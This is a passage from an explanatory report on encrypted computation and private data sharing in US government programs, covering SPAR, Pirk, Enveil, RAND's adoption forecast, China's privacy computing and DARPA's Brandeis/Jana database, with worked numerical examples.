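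Suppose each list contains four names. A public function turns each name into a number. The TSA raises its numbers to a secret power, here 3, and the airline raises its numbers to another secret power, here 5. Both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power.

| List | Name | Number | After the owner's power | After both powers |
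|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch list | Adler | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Watch list | Brandt | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Watch list | Castillo | 4 | 18 | **3** |
| Watch list | Doyle | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Passengers | Castillo | 4 | 12 | **3** |
| Passengers | Fischer | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Passengers | Grant | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Passengers | Hughes | 12 | 18 | 13 |

Cubing a number and then raising it to the fifth power gives the same result in either order, so a name on both lists ends up as the same number. The airline returns the TSA's four numbers in their original order, and the TSA sees that the third, Castillo, matches a passenger. If the airline shuffled them first, the TSA would learn only that there was one match. Real protocols can replace 23 with a number hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the names from the results.

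Each side still learns how long the other's list is. The airline will also find out about Castillo if officers stop him or her at the gate. False inputs are as much of a problem as they were for the navies, because the TSA could enter the telephone directory as its own list and recover the entire passenger list.

The protocol also misses spelling variations, because it finds only exact matches and turns "Castillo" and "Castilo" into unrelated numbers. RAND suggests that matching people reliably may require more data than a name, so it kept the watch list among the possible uses of PROCEED's slower methods.

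### Searchable encryption

Both methods have to process all the data for each new question. *Searchable encryption* avoids this by preparing an index in advance. The owner encrypts the records and places them on a server. For each word in the records, the owner also uses a secret key to compute a code, and stores it in the index beside an encrypted list of the records that contain the word. To search for Castillo, someone sends the code for that name. The server finds the code in the index and returns the matching records, still encrypted, without having the key.

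A searcher that is not the owner must get the code without revealing the name, and the arithmetic from the last example makes this possible. The TSA cubes Castillo's number, 4, and sends the airline the result, 18. The airline raises this to its secret power and returns 3. The TSA then reverses the cubing, which in this small system means raising 3 to the fourth power, and gets 12. The airline would have computed the same number directly from the name, but it has not seen the name.

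In their survey *SoK* (2017), Fuller, Varia and colleagues trace encrypted search to a scheme from 2000 in which the server had to scan roughly the whole database. By 2017, researchers had tested systems on billions of records, and several companies were selling products.

This faster method lets the server see which index entry each search uses and which records it returns, information known as the access pattern. The server can also tell when someone repeats a search, because the code is the same.

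### The SPAR program

IARPA's Security and Privacy Assurance Research (SPAR) program ran from October 2011 to June 2014. It followed a program that had searched single fields in databases of modest size. *IARPA Releases Research Report on Security and Privacy Assurance*, an official notice, lists three goals: private database queries, private subscriptions to a stream of documents, and efficient homomorphic encryption for queries. SPAR made the most progress on database queries.

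*Security and Privacy Assurance Research (SPAR) Pilot Final Report* (Fuller, Mitchell and colleagues, 2015), written by the program's evaluators at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, gives the fullest account. IARPA set twelve security requirements. The database owner was not to see the questions, the searcher was to see only matching records, and the server holding the encrypted data was to see neither. The owner also had to be able to forbid certain kinds of question without seeing what anyone asked. In the watch-list case, such a rule might let the TSA look up one name on one flight but not list everyone flying to Karachi.

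Nearly every search of the watch list would find nobody, so the fact that a search had found someone would be sensitive. IARPA therefore required that neither the owner nor the server be able to tell a search with one result from a search with none, but no team fully achieved this.

SPAR gained much of its speed by giving the encrypted database to a separate server that belonged to neither side. The security proofs generally assumed that this server followed the protocol and did not conspire with the owner or the searcher. The TSA and an airline would need to find a third organisation that both trusted to do this. That organisation could not read the data, so it would have much less power than an ordinary custodian.

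Four teams took part in the first phase and two in the second. Three of the systems later reached a pilot:

| System | Team | How it searches | What it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIND SEER | Columbia University and Bell Labs | Works down a tree of encrypted word summaries, using garbled circuits | Which branches the search visits |
| ESPADA | IBM and the University of California, Irvine | Looks up the first term in an index, then checks those records for the other terms | Which records match the first term together with each other term |
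| Stealth | Stealth Software Technologies | Works down a sorted tree for each field, using private information retrieval | How many records match each term |

*ESPADA*, a 2011 slide deck by Jarecki, Tsudik and colleagues, lists Craig Gentry among the IBM researchers on the team. Gentry had shown in 2009 that fully homomorphic encryption was possible, but the team's system relied mainly on much faster methods, related to the blinded code in the Castillo example.

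The designs were fast on different kinds of searches. In BLIND SEER, the summary at each branch showed whether a word probably occurred below it. A search for "John" and "Smith" was quick if the database contained one John Smith and no other Johns or Smiths. If Johns and Smiths alternated but there was no John Smith, nearly every branch appeared to contain a match, and the search had to visit them all. ESPADA's speed depended on the order of the search terms. A search for a particular social security number and "female" took less than a second, but with the terms reversed, so that the system began with every woman in the database, it took a day. Stealth took about 13 seconds to work through its trees and 0.08 seconds for each record it returned, almost regardless of the query.

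### How the tests went

Fuller and colleagues checked the teams' security proofs and tested each system for a week in each phase. They compared the systems with MySQL and MariaDB, two ordinary databases. The largest test database held 100 million invented records of about 100 kilobytes each, or 10 terabytes in total.

Their report gives three versions of the speed target: at most five times slower than an ordinary database, at most ten times slower, and at most five times slower plus eight seconds. The extra eight seconds matter most for short searches. If an ordinary database answers in 0.01 seconds, the first version allows 0.05 seconds, while the third allows just over eight seconds, which is about 800 times slower.

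By the end of the program, the teams could answer many queries on the largest database within three times the ordinary time, and ESPADA was sometimes faster than the ordinary database. This was an achievement, but the test conditions were favourable. Large records take any system a while to fetch, which makes the delay added by protection look smaller, and ESPADA was slower than the ordinary database when the records were short. The evaluators also put ESPADA's search terms in the best order. BLIND SEER met the target for all exact-value searches on the largest database, but for at most a third of its searches for a range of values.

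In July 2015 IARPA tested BLIND SEER, ESPADA and Stealth on real government data in a classified cloud. Ten government database users took part, and the evaluators later replayed 202 of their queries on each system.

| System | Median, simple queries | Median, complex queries | Slowest query |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIND SEER | 145 seconds | 343 seconds | 15 hours |
| ESPADA | 1.08 seconds | 4.28 seconds | 54 minutes |
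| Stealth | 18.2 seconds | 18.7 seconds | 3 minutes |
| MySQL | 0.03 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 51 seconds |

Based on median times, ESPADA was about 30 times slower than MySQL, Stealth was 100 to 600 times slower, and BLIND SEER was thousands of times slower. Only ESPADA's medians would have met the looser target, which allowed an extra eight seconds. The evaluators had accidentally filled the test database with 8.3 million duplicates of 1.7 million real records. This may have hurt BLIND SEER especially, because its speed depends on how varied the data are. Its developers later said they had made it at least five times faster, but the evaluators did not test this claim.

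The users nevertheless found the speed acceptable on the whole. They cared more about predictable search times than about the average, which favoured Stealth over BLIND SEER. They would accept a slower system if it gave them data they could not otherwise get. Fuller and colleagues concluded that there was little point in installing SPAR where agencies already shared data, because users would notice only the delay. The users' approval is hard to interpret, however, because the data were too sensitive for them to try the ordinary database for comparison, and they may just have liked the new web interface.

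The systems were less good at enforcing rules on permitted questions. In a separate test, the evaluators tried three such rules, including one requiring a search to cover fewer than 94 days, and no system enforced all three correctly. BLIND SEER blocked every forbidden query but also many legitimate ones. ESPADA needed about 600 lines to express the three rules and still let forbidden queries through. This would be a serious failing for the watch list, because ordinary passengers would depend on such rules to protect them from a curious government.

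The systems also served only one user at a time and struggled with databases that gained millions of records a day. None could yet match variant spellings of a name, a feature the evaluators considered necessary for more advanced uses.

### Reading the access pattern

An attacker who already knows something about the data can often use the leaks in these systems to work out the rest, even though none of the leaks exposes a name directly. The 2017 survey by Fuller and colleagues examines a range of these attacks on encrypted search.

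The simplest attack relies on counting. Suppose an attacker breaks into the server that holds an airline's encrypted records and has an old passenger list from another source. One search returns 17 records. If Castillo is the only surname that appears about 17 times on the old list, the attacker can guess what the searcher asked and what those 17 encrypted records contain. When several names are equally common, the attacker can tell them apart by checking which records different searches have in common. A search for a surname and a search for a destination might share four records, and only one pair of surname and destination on the old list may fit. Each search the attacker identifies makes the next one easier to identify.

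An attacker who can add documents to the database does not need an old list. Adding documents is realistic if the database stores incoming email, for example. To learn which of 1,024 words someone is searching for, the attacker can plant ten messages, each containing half the words, with every word in a different combination of messages. The combination that the search returns identifies the word, because ten yes-or-no answers distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities.

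The airline would be the best-informed attacker because it knows what is in its database. If it could see which records a search returned, it could usually tell which name the TSA had searched for. Searchable encryption therefore offers the TSA hardly any protection if the airline also runs the server. This is why SPAR's separate server matters, and why collusion between the server and the database owner would be so damaging.

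Some commercial systems leaked even more. They gave equal values the same encrypted form so that an ordinary database could search them. An attacker could count how often each encrypted value occurred, even if no one had run a search. SPAR's requirements ruled this out.

Designers can hide more of the access pattern, but each defence costs time or storage:

- **Padding** adds dummy records to the results. If every search returns a multiple of 20 records, a name with 17 matches looks the same as one with 12. Overlaps between searches may still show.
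- **Oblivious RAM** moves and re-encrypts records whenever someone reads them, so that the server sees what look like random accesses. Each search then takes many reads and writes instead of one, and the number of results remains visible unless the designer also adds padding.
- **Rebuilding the index** from time to time stops an attacker from combining old observations with new ones. BLIND SEER had a reset of this kind, because its leak grew with every search.
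- **Private information retrieval inside the index** hides which entries a search uses. Stealth took this approach, and its 13-second delay was the price.

How much a leak matters depends on what the attacker already knows, which a security proof cannot determine. Fuller and colleagues recommended studying how the leaks would affect each application before any agency used SPAR long term. They had not done this for the pilot, and no one had evaluated the security of the features that the teams added for it, including Stealth's ability to combine search terms.

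### Pirk and Enveil

IARPA (2014) asked for information on a possible extension of SPAR to secure multiparty computation. The National Security Agency (NSA) had written its own retrieval software, Pirk, and offered it to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Pirk used homomorphic encryption to search data where it was stored without revealing the question. In the Apache Software Foundation's *Pirk Proposal*, the developers wrote that there was "already operational use of Pirk", but they did not name the users or describe the data. Because the developers worked for the government, their statement is stronger evidence than a vendor's advertisement.

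According to board minutes in the Apache Software Foundation's *Pirk* (2017), the Pirk project began in June 2016 and released its first version that August. By March 2017 work had stalled, and the remaining participants agreed to retire the project. Its mentors explained that most of the original developers were no longer available and that newcomers had not had time to acquire their expertise. The NSA may have continued to use its own version after the public project ended.

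Ellison Anne Williams, one of Pirk's initial developers, founded Enveil, which sells encrypted search. Enveil (2017) announced an investment from In-Q-Tel, the nonprofit fund that invests in technology for the US intelligence agencies. The investment shows that the agencies were interested, but not that any of them used the product.

Enveil's clearest link to the analyst's problem is an Air Force small-business award titled *Cognitive Aerosapce Trusted Edge Sensing*, which began in 2019 and totaled about $1.8 million. The software was meant to let people on the military's secret and top-secret networks search data on unclassified ones, including commercial and publicly available data, without revealing what they were looking for. According to the award's abstract, which reads like the company's own description, US Special Operations Command completed a pilot of a version that does not require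 the data's owner to install Enveil's software. Because an ordinary database cannot process an encrypted question, some other machine must presumably hold a copy of the data or translate the question into a form the database can read, and users would need to know which.

Enveil (2024) announced work for the Army on a related problem, running encrypted machine-learning models on less trusted systems so that nobody there could inspect them. In May 2025 the company announced a contract from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. ExecutiveBiz reports that this project would use the software to analyse and share data about activity in space, in partnership with the US Space Force.

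Enveil (2026) announced a partnership in September with Carahsoft, a technology distributor, to sell the software more widely. Carahsoft's *Stop Moving Your Data and Start Using it, Securely* describes Enveil as "deployed and operational today" but names no agency that uses it. The Special Operations Command pilot remains the most specific public evidence that government staff have tried the product.

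## RAND's 2014 forecast of who would adopt the technology

While PROCEED was running, DARPA asked Martin Libicki and three colleagues at RAND whether funding this mathematics would help the United States more than its rivals. The research was unclassified, so engineers in Russia and China could read the results as soon as American engineers could. The United States would gain an advantage only if it had more use for the results than its rivals did.

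RAND had seen such a difference in another DARPA program, SAFER, which developed ways to communicate over networks that an enemy might control. The same tools helped activists evade censorship. Anyone could obtain them, but they threatened only governments that took censorship seriously, which were autocracies. To find out whether encrypted computation would have a similarly uneven effect, RAND first asked who would want it.

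### The middle band of trust

Partners who fully trust each other have no reason to use encrypted computation. They can share their data with each other and use ordinary encryption to keep outsiders from reading it in transit.

Partners who hardly trust each other will not adopt the technology, however good the cryptography is, because encryption hides one side's data but does not make the other side honest or competent. A cloud company that cannot read its client's files can still double its fees, return wrong answers or withhold the results until the client pays. In a joint computation, a partner can enter false data designed to expose the other side's secrets.

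The technology therefore suits only parties that trust each other to supply true data or run the right calculation, but not to see each other's secrets. Even these parties need it only if they cannot find a custodian.

This makes the effect of a change in trust hard to predict. If a scandal makes companies more suspicious of cloud providers, some that had left their data unencrypted may start to compute on encrypted data, while others that already did so may bring the work in house because they no longer expect the provider to deal honestly. If encrypted computation is expensive, companies may go straight from unencrypted data in the cloud to their own machines. A rise in trust can cause these shifts in reverse.

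RAND explains the middle band with a model from economics, in which a principal gives a task to an agent whose effort it cannot observe. A cloud provider might cut its spending on security, for example, and its clients might never learn of the resulting break-in. Economists call this moral hazard. The model includes four ways of keeping the agent honest:

| Source of good conduct | What deters the agent | Main difficulty |
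|---|---|---|
| Contract | Pay that depends on performance | Nobody can foresee and monitor everything |
| Social norms | Loss of standing, or a bad conscience | The parties must belong to the same community |
| Law | Penalties for breaching a duty of care or loyalty | The principal needs evidence that will stand up in court |
| Market | Loss of reputation, or expulsion from a professional network | An agent that plans to leave soon has little to lose |

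The principal can hand over its data if these work well, and will not hire the agent if they all fail. In between, encrypted computation can protect the data by removing the agent's opportunity to misuse it. A principal should choose this when it does not fully trust the agent and monitoring the agent would cost more than the extra computing.

### Reasons not to pay for secrecy

Even partners in the middle band may decide that their secrets are not worth the expense of protecting. A thief who steals a bank password will use it, because he had already decided to take the money and needed only the password. Most secrets are less likely to change what someone does. A company that learns the specifications of a rival's next product, for example, might or might not change its research plans. If a change of plan would cost the rival $10 million and the leak has a 2 percent chance of causing one,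 protecting the secret is worth at most $200,000. A manager can therefore decide to risk a leak using the same calculation that leads a cautious official to withhold an email.

Legal restrictions may also prevent adoption. RAND found that laws forbidding the exchange of data made no exception for encrypted data. An exception was unnecessary when nobody could use such data without the key, but without one, an agency's lawyers have grounds to block a protocol that would reveal nothing. Contracts and internal policies can have the same effect. Courts might refuse to accept a mathematical proof of security, or doubt that the proof holds for the actual software. Some organisations also want a person to check incoming data for errors, which is impossible if nobody can read the data.

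One consideration in favour of the technology is that the slowdown matters little for small, rare calculations. RAND imagines a company that fills a rented machine's storage with its accounts but needs only a tenth of a second of computing a year, for its annual report. A ten-million-fold slowdown would stretch this to eleven and a half days, or about 3 percent of the year. If a year of computing costs as much as a year of storage, encryption adds about 3 percent to the storage bill.

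When every member of a coalition must contribute data, the member most afraid of disclosure can stop the whole computation by refusing. Hiding the data is then worth as much as the entire result, even if the other members would lose little from disclosure.

### Cheaper substitutes

RAND also lists ways to protect data without computing on it in encrypted form:

| Substitute | How it works | Weakness |
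|---|---|---|
| In-house computing | The owner runs the calculation on its own machines | It fails if a partner holds essential data or software |
| Trusted third party | A custodian computes on everyone's data | The more parties there are, the harder it is to find one |
| Sealed hardware | The provider sets aside a guarded machine, or the client decrypts data only inside a tamper-proof processor | Someone could add a hidden cable or swap a part during maintenance |
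| Removing context | The parties compute on bare numbers and encrypt the labels | Patterns may identify the data, as with a series that follows the daily temperature |
| Decoys | The client hides a real question among false ones | A well-informed server can discard the implausible ones |
| Sampling | The parties compare random portions of their data | A more precise answer reveals more |
| A jointly watched machine | The parties compute in the same room and then erase everything | They have to meet and inspect the machine |

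The jointly watched machine is a computer with no outside connections. Its operating system and algorithms are built into its hardware. Each side brings its data on a USB stick. The machine prints the answer on paper, and both sides check that the page contains nothing else. They then wipe the sticks and the machine's memory.

Two navies could compare their exercise plans this way at full speed. They would have to trust their experts to find any hidden transmitter, but officers might find that more reassuring than a mathematical proof they cannot follow. The method is much less convenient if the navies revise their plans every day.

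Using decoys doesn't require a meeting. RAND gives the example of someone who fears an ambush and wants driving directions from a server that the attackers may have penetrated. The client asks for a million routes, only one of them real. If encryption makes a search ten million times slower, a million ordinary searches take a tenth as long as one encrypted search. But attackers who know roughly where the client is going might rule out 99 percent of the routes, and with more information they might identify the real one.

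The ten-million-fold figure sometimes overstates the substitutes' advantage, because RAND applied it to both main methods even though multiparty computation was often much faster.

### Can checks, penalties or a shared fear replace trust?

The lower edge of the middle band depends on how easily a partner can cheat. RAND describes how two adversaries might do without trust. One country tells another that it has ten missiles in a hundred silos, but will not reveal which silos are full. The other country picks one silo to open. The first then moves its missiles, and the second picks again. After a hundred looks, the inspectors should have found a missile about ten times, or about twenty times if there were really twenty missiles. They learn the number of missiles in the silos without learning where the missiles are now, though the owner could still hide others elsewhere.

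Such checks would widen the band wherever the parties can compare an input with something in the physical world. They do not address other misconduct, such as withdrawing halfway through.

Penalties could also deter lying if they exceed the liar's gain divided by the chance of detection. With a one-in-ten chance, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. Companies can write a fine into their contract, but states usually have no court that could enforce one. Their main penalty is to stop cooperating, which matters only to a state that wants to use the arrangement again. States could make detection more likely by depositing sealed copies of their inputs and opening them once the information is no longer sensitive. This might work for a relief convoy's route, but how a submarine usually operates can stay sensitive for years.

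Participants need to trust each other least when lying would hurt the liar. A navy that submits a false exercise plan, for example, does not find out whether its real submarines are in danger. With unlimited runs of the comparison, it could submit its true plan once and then submit false ones to learn the other side's secrets. If each side may run the comparison only once, a navy that uses its turn to submit a false plan gives up the warning it needs, so the limit encourages honesty as well as reducing leakage.

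A shared fear of accidents does not remove every conflict. A satellite operator might exaggerate the risk of a collision to make the other operator use fuel to move out of the way. But both would still want to know about a real danger, even if they disliked each other.

RAND's claim that very low trust prevents cooperation is too strong if trust means goodwill. Syria, one of the study's own examples of a coalition partner, joined the 1991 war against Iraq without being an American ally. RAND could answer that such partners are already in the middle band, because its definition of trust includes a calculation of what the other side would gain by cheating. But under that definition, the claim is nearly the same as saying that people do not cooperate when they expect to be cheated.

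### The forecast

RAND could not say whether anyone would adopt the technology. If anyone did, it expected the United States and similar countries to do so faster than Russia and China, mainly for three political reasons:

- **Autonomy.** Americans can often keep information from their government. In an authoritarian state, encryption protects secrets only from other private parties, and the state has little reason to let slow computation get in its way.
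- **Coalitions.** The United States had worked with more coalition partners than Russia or China over the previous twenty years, and this was unlikely to change in the next twenty.
- **Legal limits on surveillance.** American investigators could search encrypted records and see only those that gave them legal grounds to look further. Authoritarian governments could simply read everything.

Coalitions are a limited source of demand for the technology. The closest allies share much of their information openly, so an alliance creates demand only if its members distrust each other enough to want encryption but not so much that they refuse to cooperate. Each new kind of question also requires a new algorithm, so users cannot improvise queries during an operation. RAND considered this limitation acceptable because the partners most likely to insist on encryption would rarely take part in improvised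 operations.

Of the two rivals, China and Russia, RAND expected China to adopt the technology first. It compared surveys of trust with internet searches for "data encryption", "data protection" and "information security". In Russia, people searched more for "data protection" and "information security" in regions where fewer people trusted the government or the police. In China, people searched more for "data encryption" and "information security" in provinces where fewer people trusted one another.

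This evidence is weak because the searches concerned data security in general, and the analysis fitted straight lines even though the middle-band theory predicts that demand rises and then falls as trust increases. The Chinese results for trust in the government are also identical to those for trust in the police, to the last digit, which is almost certainly a mistake.

Search data also suggested that the United States might not lead adoption. In 2012, Google searches for homomorphic encryption from China overtook those from the United States, although Google had by then largely withdrawn from the Chinese market.

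### China and the United States by 2026

China developed an industry around these methods under the name "privacy computing". The term also covers federated learning, in which organisations train a model together by exchanging model updates instead of their data. BestHub's *Privacy Computing* summarises a 2021 study, led by a Chinese state research academy and the financial technology company Ant Group, that found exploratory use in finance, healthcare and government but no large-scale adoption.

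The Chinese state then included these methods in its plans. NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), which China's economic planning agency issued with two other bodies, lists privacy-preserving computing platforms among the facilities for moving data between regions, departments and industries. Pilots are scheduled to run until 2026, and the main structure is due to be complete by 2029. The National Data Administration's *可信数据空间发展行动计划（2024—2028年）* (2024) calls for more than 100 "trusted data spaces" by 2028, in which organisations share data under agreed rules. According to CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, data infrastructure is among the 109 major engineering projects in the five-year plan that runs to 2030.

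The documented uses are mostly commercial. Ant sells a platform that, according to Alibaba Cloud's *What is Ant Privacy-Preserving Computation Platform*, offers multiparty computation, private set intersection, enclaves and differential privacy. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, describes how Ant's international arm and a digital wallet company combined several of these methods to predict which of their shared customers would redeem a voucher. BestHub's *Privacy Computing Case Study* reports that two Chinese banks built a joint credit risk model with Ant's software, but the study reads like the vendor's own account.

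These cases undermine part of the argument from autonomy. RAND was right that encryption in China would protect secrets mainly from other private parties, but it underestimated how useful that would be to a government that wants companies to pool their data. The state can promote secrecy between two banks while keeping its power to inspect both.

American leadership in standards, which RAND counted as a minor advantage, is also less secure than it seemed. The IEEE, a US-based engineering association, has a group working on how different privacy computing systems can operate together. The members named in IEEE's *Interworking Framework for Privacy-Preserving Computation* are all Chinese companies and institutions, including Tencent, Alipay and China Mobile.

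China relies heavily on compulsion to make government departments share data. Xinhua's *China unveils new regulations on government data sharing* (2025) reports that rules that took effect in August 2025 forbid departments from collecting data again if shared data would suffice. Trivium China's *State Council releases government data sharing regulations* (2025) adds that departments at every level must join a central sharing system. This fits the expectation that an organisation will not pay to hide data from a body that can demand it.

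Companies are harder to persuade. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff report for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that official exchanges handled or registered about 20 percent of China's data transactions in 2024, up from less than 5 percent in 2021. Most data still changed hands through private agreements. Large technology companies kept their best data to themselves, and many datasets on the exchanges were duplicates or of poor quality. Encryption would not solve the quality problem, because a buyer gains little from computing secretly on data they cannot trust.

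The US government continued to fund research. *DARPA's Investments in Real World Cryptography* (Baron, 2019) lists five DARPA programs, four of which involved multiparty computation. Fully homomorphic encryption remained slow. DARPA (2021) said that a calculation that takes a millisecond on a laptop would take weeks with it, which implies a slowdown of at least a billionfold. The military services and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attended the opening meetings of a program DARPA began that year to build faster chips (Defense One, 2021), which shows that they were interested in the technology but not that they used it.

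The technology has commercial uses beyond the government's work with Pirk and Enveil. Apple, for example, has used homomorphic encryption in iPhones since 2024 to look up unknown callers in a company's database without revealing their numbers.

These examples do not establish which country uses the technology more. China's commercial projects also do not test the argument from coalitions, because a joint credit model is little evidence of whether states will compare war plans.

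## Brandeis and the attempt to build a private database, 2015 to 2020

PROCEED and SPAR had sped up particular kinds of computing on hidden data, but cryptographers still had to build each new application. In 2015 DARPA began Brandeis to turn these methods into components that ordinary programmers could use. Its most ambitious product was Jana, a database intended to answer almost any question without showing its contents to the people running it.

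### Data for one purpose only

DARPA named the program after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who had written an essay on the right to privacy in 1890. The agency wanted systems that would let people use private data only for its intended purpose. Route Fifty's *DARPA to pursue 'revolutionary' privacy tools* (2015) describes this as shifting the means of protecting data from its users to its owners. For instance, a hospital that gives its records to researchers relies on their promise to study only one disease. If it takes part in a multiparty computation instead, the researchers receive only the agreed result. They cannot study anything else unless the hospital agrees to another computation.

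The plan was for four and a half years of work in three phases, each ending with a demonstration. DARPA divided it into four technical areas:

- privacy-preserving computation, to make the methods faster and easier to combine
- human data interaction, to help owners decide how others may use their data
- experimental systems, to try out the other groups' work
- metrics and analysis, to measure how much privacy each system provides and what it costs

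Raytheon BBN's *Privacy-Enhanced Android Research and Legacy Systems (PEARLS)* (2021), the final report on the phone research, says that the groups formed three teams at their first meeting. The mobile team worked on phones, and the enterprise team worked on sharing between organisations, including a coalition delivering disaster relief. The third team worked on sensor networks. It installed more than 7,000 sensors in a university building in Irvine, California, and later took its software aboard Navy ships.

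The research institute SRI International received the largest known contract, $8.5 million for the enterprise work (Biometric Update, *SRI wins DARPA contract exploring data privacy technologies*). Galois received $6.3 million for Jana (Route Fifty, *Galois wins DARPA funding for private data as a service*), and the University of Massachusetts Amherst received $2.8 million for data management tools (Dissent, 2015, *UMass Amherst Computer scientists receive grant to enhance data privacy*).

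### Four managers

John Launchbury started the program. Jeremy Epstein was managing it by October 2016, Dave Gunning by April 2017 and Josh Baron by November 2017. Baron stayed until the end.

The changes did not help one project, which aimed to score the trustworthiness of anonymous reports, such as a witness's photograph, without linking several reports to one person. Epstein approved it in October 2016, but its lead researcher resigned a month later. Gunning approved it again the next April under a new lead, who could not start until July. Baron cancelled it that November, and it produced no lasting results.

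Baron also ended work on an idea that Launchbury had used to explain the program. AFCEA reported that Launchbury imagined police sending phones a "visual fingerprint" of a suspect, which each phone would compare with the faces in its owner's photographs. The mobile team built three versions of a similar system. Each version reduced faces to lists of numbers, which a server compared with lists made from pictures of wanted people. Raytheon BBN writes that these transformations did not give a sufficient mathematical guarantee of privacy. Ending the work was probably right, since attacks on encrypted search had already shown how much an attacker can reconstruct from data that looks scrambled.

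### One question, three ways to store the answer

Most organisations keep their records in relational databases, which store data in tables and are queried in a language called SQL. Galois wanted analysts to keep using SQL while Jana handled the cryptography. Jana's administrator could choose to store each kind of data unencrypted, under encryption that preserves some property of the data, or as secret shares.

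Suppose a relief agency wants to know how many of its four patients are over 60. The table shows their ages in each form, with the shares computed modulo 100 and split between two servers.

| Patient | Age in the clear | Order-preserving code | Secret shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 212 | 61 and 73 |
| 2 | 71 | 468 | 18 and 53 |
| 3 | 58 | 377 | 95 and 63 |
| 4 | 66 | 430 | 27 and 39 |

If the ages are unencrypted, an ordinary database finds patients 2 and 4 immediately, but whoever runs it can read every age.

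With order-preserving encryption, a higher age always gets a higher code. Jana encrypts 60 the same way, say as 391, and the database looks for codes above 391. The search is nearly as fast because the database can keep the codes in a sorted index. The operator cannot read the ages but learns which patients matched and how all four rank by age. For a column such as home town, where order does not matter, Jana can use encryption that preserves only equality, so the same town always gets the same code.

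With secret shares, the servers must use a multiparty protocol to compare each age with 60. Each comparison produces a 1 or a 0, which is also split into shares. The servers add up the results and reveal only the total, 2. They never learn which patients are over 60, but they have to process every row.

A single query can use data stored in more than one form. Suppose the agency asks how many patients over 60 are infected, and stores ages as order-preserving codes and infections as shares. Jana splits the SQL into two parts. The ordinary database selects the patients over 60, and the protocol counts infections among those rows alone. If 2,000 of 100,000 patients are over 60, the protocol processes one-fiftieth as many rows, but the operator learns which 2,000 patients they are.

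### Multiplying with prepared numbers

Jana handled the secret shares with a protocol called SPDZ and later with its successor, SCALE. Both do much of the computation for multiplication before anyone submits a query. In this offline phase, the servers prepare shares of random numbers a and b and of their product c.

To multiply two secret values x and y, the servers reveal only the differences d = x − a and e = y − b. These disclose nothing, because a and b are random and nobody knows them. The product is then

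xy = c + d × b + e × a + d × e.

If a is 7, b is 5 and c is 35 in the earlier example of 4 ships and 12 tonnes of fuel, then d is −3, e is 7, and the formula gives 35 − 15 + 49 − 21 = 48. Since every server knows d and e, each can compute its share of the result alone. Every multiplication uses up one prepared set of numbers. SPDZ also uses check values to guard against malicious servers.

### Why joins were slow

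Many useful queries match records across several tables, an operation called a join. Galois' *Jana* (2017) gives an example from an imagined epidemic. The query joins five tables to find people under one local authority who had caught the disease by a certain date and had neither recovered nor died.

Suppose one table lists 10,000 patients and another lists 1,000 clinics. An ordinary database looks up each patient's clinic in an index, which takes about 10,000 quick steps. If both tables are stored as secret shares, nobody is allowed to learn which clinic matches which patient. The simplest method therefore compares every patient with every clinic, which takes ten million comparisons, each made up of many multiplications.

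When the project ended, Galois called the speed of its secret-sharing queries disappointing. Queries with many joins, or with one query nested inside another, took up to 10,000 times as long as they would have without protection, so a query that normally takes one second could take nearly three hours.

In 2017 Galois said Jana answered queries in seconds and handled tens of thousands of records, moving towards hundreds of thousands. In *Jana*, a talk the following year, team member Sarwate gave the same number of records but said queries took "seconds to hours". SPAR's systems had searched 100 million records, but they supported a much narrower range of queries and leaked more information.

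These figures come from Jana's developers, whereas MIT Lincoln Laboratory had tested SPAR's systems independently. Galois also held a Brandeis contract, described in its *TAMBA*, to measure the performance and privacy of the program's systems. But the developers had little reason to exaggerate how slow Jana was, so the 10,000-fold figure is probably fair for the hardest queries.

### Searching without messages between servers

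The sensor team, which added Jana to its own system, also looked for faster methods. *Obscure* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2020) used a form of secret sharing that lets servers search without exchanging messages.

In this form, the secret is the starting height of a randomly sloping line. Server 1 receives the line's height one step along, server 2 its height two steps along, and so on. A server learns nothing about the secret from its own height, but any two servers can combine their heights to trace the line back to its start.

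Gupta and colleagues illustrate a search with an alphabet of three letters. They write B as 0, 1, 0 and share each digit separately. The searcher does the same with the letter it is looking for. Each server multiplies its shares of the stored digits by its shares of the search digits, then adds up the three products. Multiplying two lines gives a parabola, so the searcher needs three points instead of two. In their example the servers return 43, 147 and 313. The parabola through these points has the value 3 × 43 − 3 × 147 + 313 = 1 at zero, which means the letters match, whereas a value of 0 would mean they differ.

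To finish a search in one round, the system needs two more servers for each additional letter in the search word, so a ten-letter name would need 21 servers. Even so, it could count, add and find maximum values in a table of six million rows, far more than Jana handled, though it was designed for these summaries rather than the wide range of queries that Jana supported.

### What the order of the codes reveals

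Order-preserving encryption is fast, but an attacker can often use the order to work out the data. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a company whose security staff are known to earn the most. Anyone who sees the encrypted salaries can tell that the highest one belongs to a security employee.

Sarwate described a more general test with the latitudes and longitudes of 21,000 road intersections. The attacker saw only the order of the encrypted coordinates and knew only the outer boundaries of the map, but could still place 30 percent of the intersections to within 50 kilometres. Latitude and longitude are related, because roads cluster in towns and along coasts, so the two orderings together reveal more than each does separately.

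Galois found this leakage "surprisingly stubborn", although its team developed new ways to reduce it. Gupta and colleagues avoided part of the problem by moving the salary codes into a separate table in a different order, with a secret-shared row number beside each code. A server could then find the highest salary without learning which employee earned it.

Mehrotra, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Cognizant IoT Environment for the Brandeis Program*, compared how long several ways of searching for a word took. Searching with encryption that preserves equality took 1.43 times as long as an unprotected search, but they rated it insecure. A method that hid the access pattern took 3,291 times as long as an unprotected search. Downloading the whole encrypted database and searching it locally took 11,135 times as long and was the only option they rated fully secure. Because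 this is just over three times as long as hiding the access pattern, an owner with a small database might choose to download it. Downloading is not an option for an outsider who is not supposed to see the other records.

### Adding noise that nobody knows

Jana could add noise to its answers to achieve differential privacy. A server that chose the noise alone could subtract it, so the servers had to generate the noise together under the protocol.

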